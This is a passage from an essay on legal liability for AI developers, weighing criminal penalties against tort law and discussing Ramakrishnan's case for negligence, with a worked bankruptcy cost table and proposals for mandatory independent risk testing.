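Approval would also be harder to organise for a general-purpose model. The Commissions wanted the safety standard to include a comparison with the harm that human drivers cause in Great Britain. A car has one main use, and the government has decades of accident figures. No similar benchmark exists for a model that writes software, answers medical questions and looks for flaws in hospital networks.

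### Objections to using criminal law

Fair notice is the most immediate difficulty. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people have to guess what it prohibits. A chatbot company would have to guess what "participated in a crime" means, and "reasonable precautions" is only somewhat clearer. Choi points out that the US government, in its framework for managing AI risks, acknowledged a lack of consensus on how to measure them. Developers could fairly complain that they might be tried under a standard that nobody had written down.

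Legislators can answer much of this objection. The British government published guidance on reasonable fraud-prevention procedures before its new offence took effect, and a regulator could publish similar guidance on testing AI systems. Giannini and Kwik find that Singapore, France and Britain all try to draw a "bright line" between conduct that is criminal and conduct that is not. A rule that a developer must run specified end-to-end tests before a general release would provide such a line, though it would need regular revision as models improved.

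Criminal penalties may also deter useful releases. Companies can insure against many civil claims, but not against an executive's imprisonment. An executive who could be imprisoned for an honest mistake may refuse to release a model that would help hospitals repair their systems. Slabe compares AI with transporting nuclear waste, which serves one narrow purpose, so society loses little if the law discourages some of it. He gives AI's much wider uses as a reason for allowing a defence of reasonable precautions. He expects few convictions and says the purpose is to change how companies behave.

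Punishing people who did nothing blameworthy is also unjust, as the House of Lords recognised in *R v G* when it abandoned the *Caldwell* test. A junior engineer who correctly ran the tests she was given was not careless, even if Colin may have been. A corporate offence avoids imprisoning her, but it still hurts people who had no part in the decision, because shareholders pay the fine and employees may lose their jobs.

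In Slabe's view, convicting a company is partly meant to affect the shareholders and officers behind it. This is persuasive in the case of officers who decided what to test and large investors who could have pressed them to test more, but less so in the case of somebody whose pension fund holds a few shares. But civil damages fall on the same shareholders, so this objection applies more to the stigma of conviction than to the cost. The stigma is justified if the company managed the risk badly, which is why the defence of reasonable precautions is essential to the proposal.

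### The alternative in tort

Tort law, which lets people sue for injuries that others wrongfully cause, avoids much of this difficulty. A plaintiff has to prove her case only on the balance of probabilities, and a defendant who loses does not go to prison. Legal scholars disagree about whether AI developers should pay for all the harm their models cause or only for harm caused by carelessness. Ramakrishnan defends the second rule, which is called negligence.

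His main reason is that the developer receives only part of the benefit of a model. Suppose a release causes harm worth 4 and brings benefits worth 10, of which the developer earns 3. Society is better off by 6. Under strict liability, the developer would pay 4 to earn 3, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, it would pay nothing if the release was reasonable, so it would go ahead.

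Gabriel Weil, who advocates strict liability, objects that negligence law cannot deal with harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a developer that could not rule out a lethal combination of capabilities might be negligent for releasing the model at all.

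Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. He thinks that if a model does something that would be a serious crime for a human, the victim should be able to put her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would help people who cannot find an independent expert, since many experts have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

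Bankruptcy is another reason he prefers negligence. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can buy one of three levels of safety.

| Cost of safety measures | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected damage to everyone | Developer's expected loss if always liable | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
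| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The most expensive measures are best for society. But the developer can lose only the $5 billion it has, so under strict liability it would save money by choosing the cheapest. A negligence rule works better if courts treat the $50 million measures as reasonable care, because the developer can then escape liability by spending $50 million, which costs less than the $60 million alternative.

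Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the $200 million measures too, but on his own figures that incentive is too weak. If courts insisted on those measures, a developer that cared only about its expected costs would still buy the cheapest ones and risk bankruptcy. Negligence is the better rule here, but it would not lead such a developer to do what is best for everyone else. Ramakrishnan accepts that tort law cannot give a developer adequate incentives when the possible harm exceeds what it could pay. He adds that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might take greater risks, hoping to earn enough to survive.

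Tort can also discourage developers from discovering risks, the defect with which Colin's case began. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could make this worse in one respect. A developer that releases open weights has no logs that could prove a criminal used its model, so any liability rule gives a selfish developer a reason to release them, although they are riskier. Under negligence, the developer must also consider that a jury may think this choice careless, but strict liability removes that deterrent.

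He suggests several ways for legislators to reduce the problem. A developer that injured somebody could have to pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, a developer's directors could be personally liable if the developer had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. Under the last rule, skipping end-to-end tests could be very risky for Colin's company if even one rival ran them.

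Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would be enough. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate the risks of their models and give independent people the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that they have done so. Failing to run the test would then itself be a violation, so Colin could no longer protect himself by skipping it.
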